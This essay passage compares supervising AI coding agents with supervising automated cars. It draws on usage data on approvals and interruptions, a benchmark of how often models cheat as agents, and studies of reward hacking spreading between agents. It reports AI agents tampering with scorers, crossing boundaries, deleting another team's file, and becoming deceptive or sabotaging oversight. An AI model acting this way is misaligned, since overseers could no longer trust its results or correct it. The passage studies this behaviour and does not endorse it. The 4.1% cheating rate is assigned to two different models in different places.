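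These results refute the idea that narrow training guarantees narrow behavior, but they don't refute Drexler, because every model tested was already general before fine-tuning. The bad examples changed how the model used abilities it already had. A driving program trained only on road data has no knowledge of Ponzi schemes to misuse. The experiments would be more relevant to cars if manufacturers built driving software on general models, which might also supply the knowledge of human behavior that Drexler wanted cars to have.

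### How people supervise software agents

A supervisor of an AI agent has some advantages over a driver. The agent can usually stop and wait without danger, and many of its mistakes do no harm until somebody uses the result. The best evidence on what supervisors do is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and other companies' use of Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

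Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Similarly, IIHS found that drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist became less attentive over time.

The resemblance may be misleading, because experienced users also stepped in more often. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary, which would mean they are not simply becoming complacent.

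That may well be true, but interruptions, like disengagements, count only the problems that somebody noticed. Suppose 10 in every 100 of a beginner's turns contain an error worth stopping, and the beginner stops five. An expert does harder work, where 30 in every 100 turns contain such an error, and stops nine. The expert interrupts almost twice as often but catches 30% of the errors instead of 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be doing harder tasks. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

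Users also interrupted for a mix of reasons. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone. To compare these people with the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments, researchers would have to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the users caught.

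#### Time and attention

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. In late September 2025, that threshold was under 25 minutes. These longest turns are the most like supervising a car on a long freeway trip, and they last longer than the half hour that Bainbridge considered the limit of people's attention. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with these agents, according to a later report by Anthropic.

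People supervised AI less on harder tasks. On other companies' systems, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

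Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring, but an agent takes many actions. If the irreversible ones were spread evenly and independently, the chance of at least one in 100 actions would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so most long tasks may contain none and a few may contain many. A user who checked only those actions would have far less to watch than a driver, who must monitor everything.

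#### Agents that ask for help

Claude Code can stop to ask a question, much as a Level 3 car issues a takeover request. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. This counts against Cummings's claim that language models can't judge whether their own estimates are good enough, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not ask at the right moments.

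A question from an agent is also easier to handle than a takeover request at 70 miles an hour, since the agent will wait for the answer. But asking helps only with problems that the agent treats as a reason to stop, and the agent that deleted another team's file didn't ask anyone first.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells these agents and so has a commercial interest in this argument. The evidence from cars still gives it some support, because a user can click "approve" with as little thought as Tesla drivers gave to nudging the wheel. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also acknowledges that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what their users want.

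Programming is probably a favorable case for human supervision, because people can run a program to see whether it works and review it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so supervisors may catch fewer errors.

### The model's own tendencies

If two agents get the same task and the same freedom but one cheats far more, neither task scope nor autonomy can explain the difference. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, comes close to this comparison. One of its benchmarks measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks when acting as an agent.

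| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

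Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that these take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the assigned tasks were equally broad. Benchmarks like this normally also give every model the same tools and permissions, but Faisal's account doesn't confirm that this one did. If it did, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% must come from the models themselves.

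Chance can't explain the gap between the best models and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order of the best models is uncertain, because each model completed at least 125 runs (25 scenarios with five repeats), and a rate of 0.8% would be just one run out of 125. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The least favorable assumption for Gemini 3.8 Flash is that it always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others. Even then, if the scenarios are treated as a random sample, its 95% interval would run only from about 44% to 82%.

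Skill is a more serious rival explanation, because a weaker model may cheat on jobs that it can't do honestly but a stronger model can. Gray Swan could test this by comparing models only on scenarios that all of them can complete without cheating. A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, in which case its low score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the field, though not an obvious one in this ranking.

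In San Francisco, Waymo's and Cruise's driverless taxis had different crash rates at the same automation level. Cars at the same level differ mostly in how well their software drives, while general agents also differ in which methods they will use to reach their goals.

The size of the gap matters for the argument about autonomy. If an agent cheats in a share *p* of its tasks and a supervisor catches a share *c* of the cheats, the share that gets through is *p*(1 − *c*). For the worst model in the table to do as well under supervision as the best does alone, its supervisor would need

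0.628(1 − *c*) = 0.008, or *c* ≈ 98.7%.

Few people could catch that many. The calculation assumes that the tests reflect ordinary use and, wrongly, that all cheats are equally harmful. It also leaves out what an unsupervised agent might do in the rare cases when it cheats, and those cases alone may justify having a supervisor.

Developers seem able to change these tendencies. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Training can also make them worse. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior, another case of narrow training having broad effects. Wang and colleagues had found a more limited effect. Their models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

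A model's tendencies also depend on its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

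The cheating continued beyond the original task. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' submissions to look at, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The evidence from cars doesn't show how to supervise agents that copy cheating from one another. Waymo's cars share faults, such as passing a school bus, because they run the same software, not because they copy each other, and a software update can fix them all. Vaid's results suggest that in a team of agents, catching one cheat isn't enough if the other agents have already seen it, so a supervisor would also have to remove it from their shared record.
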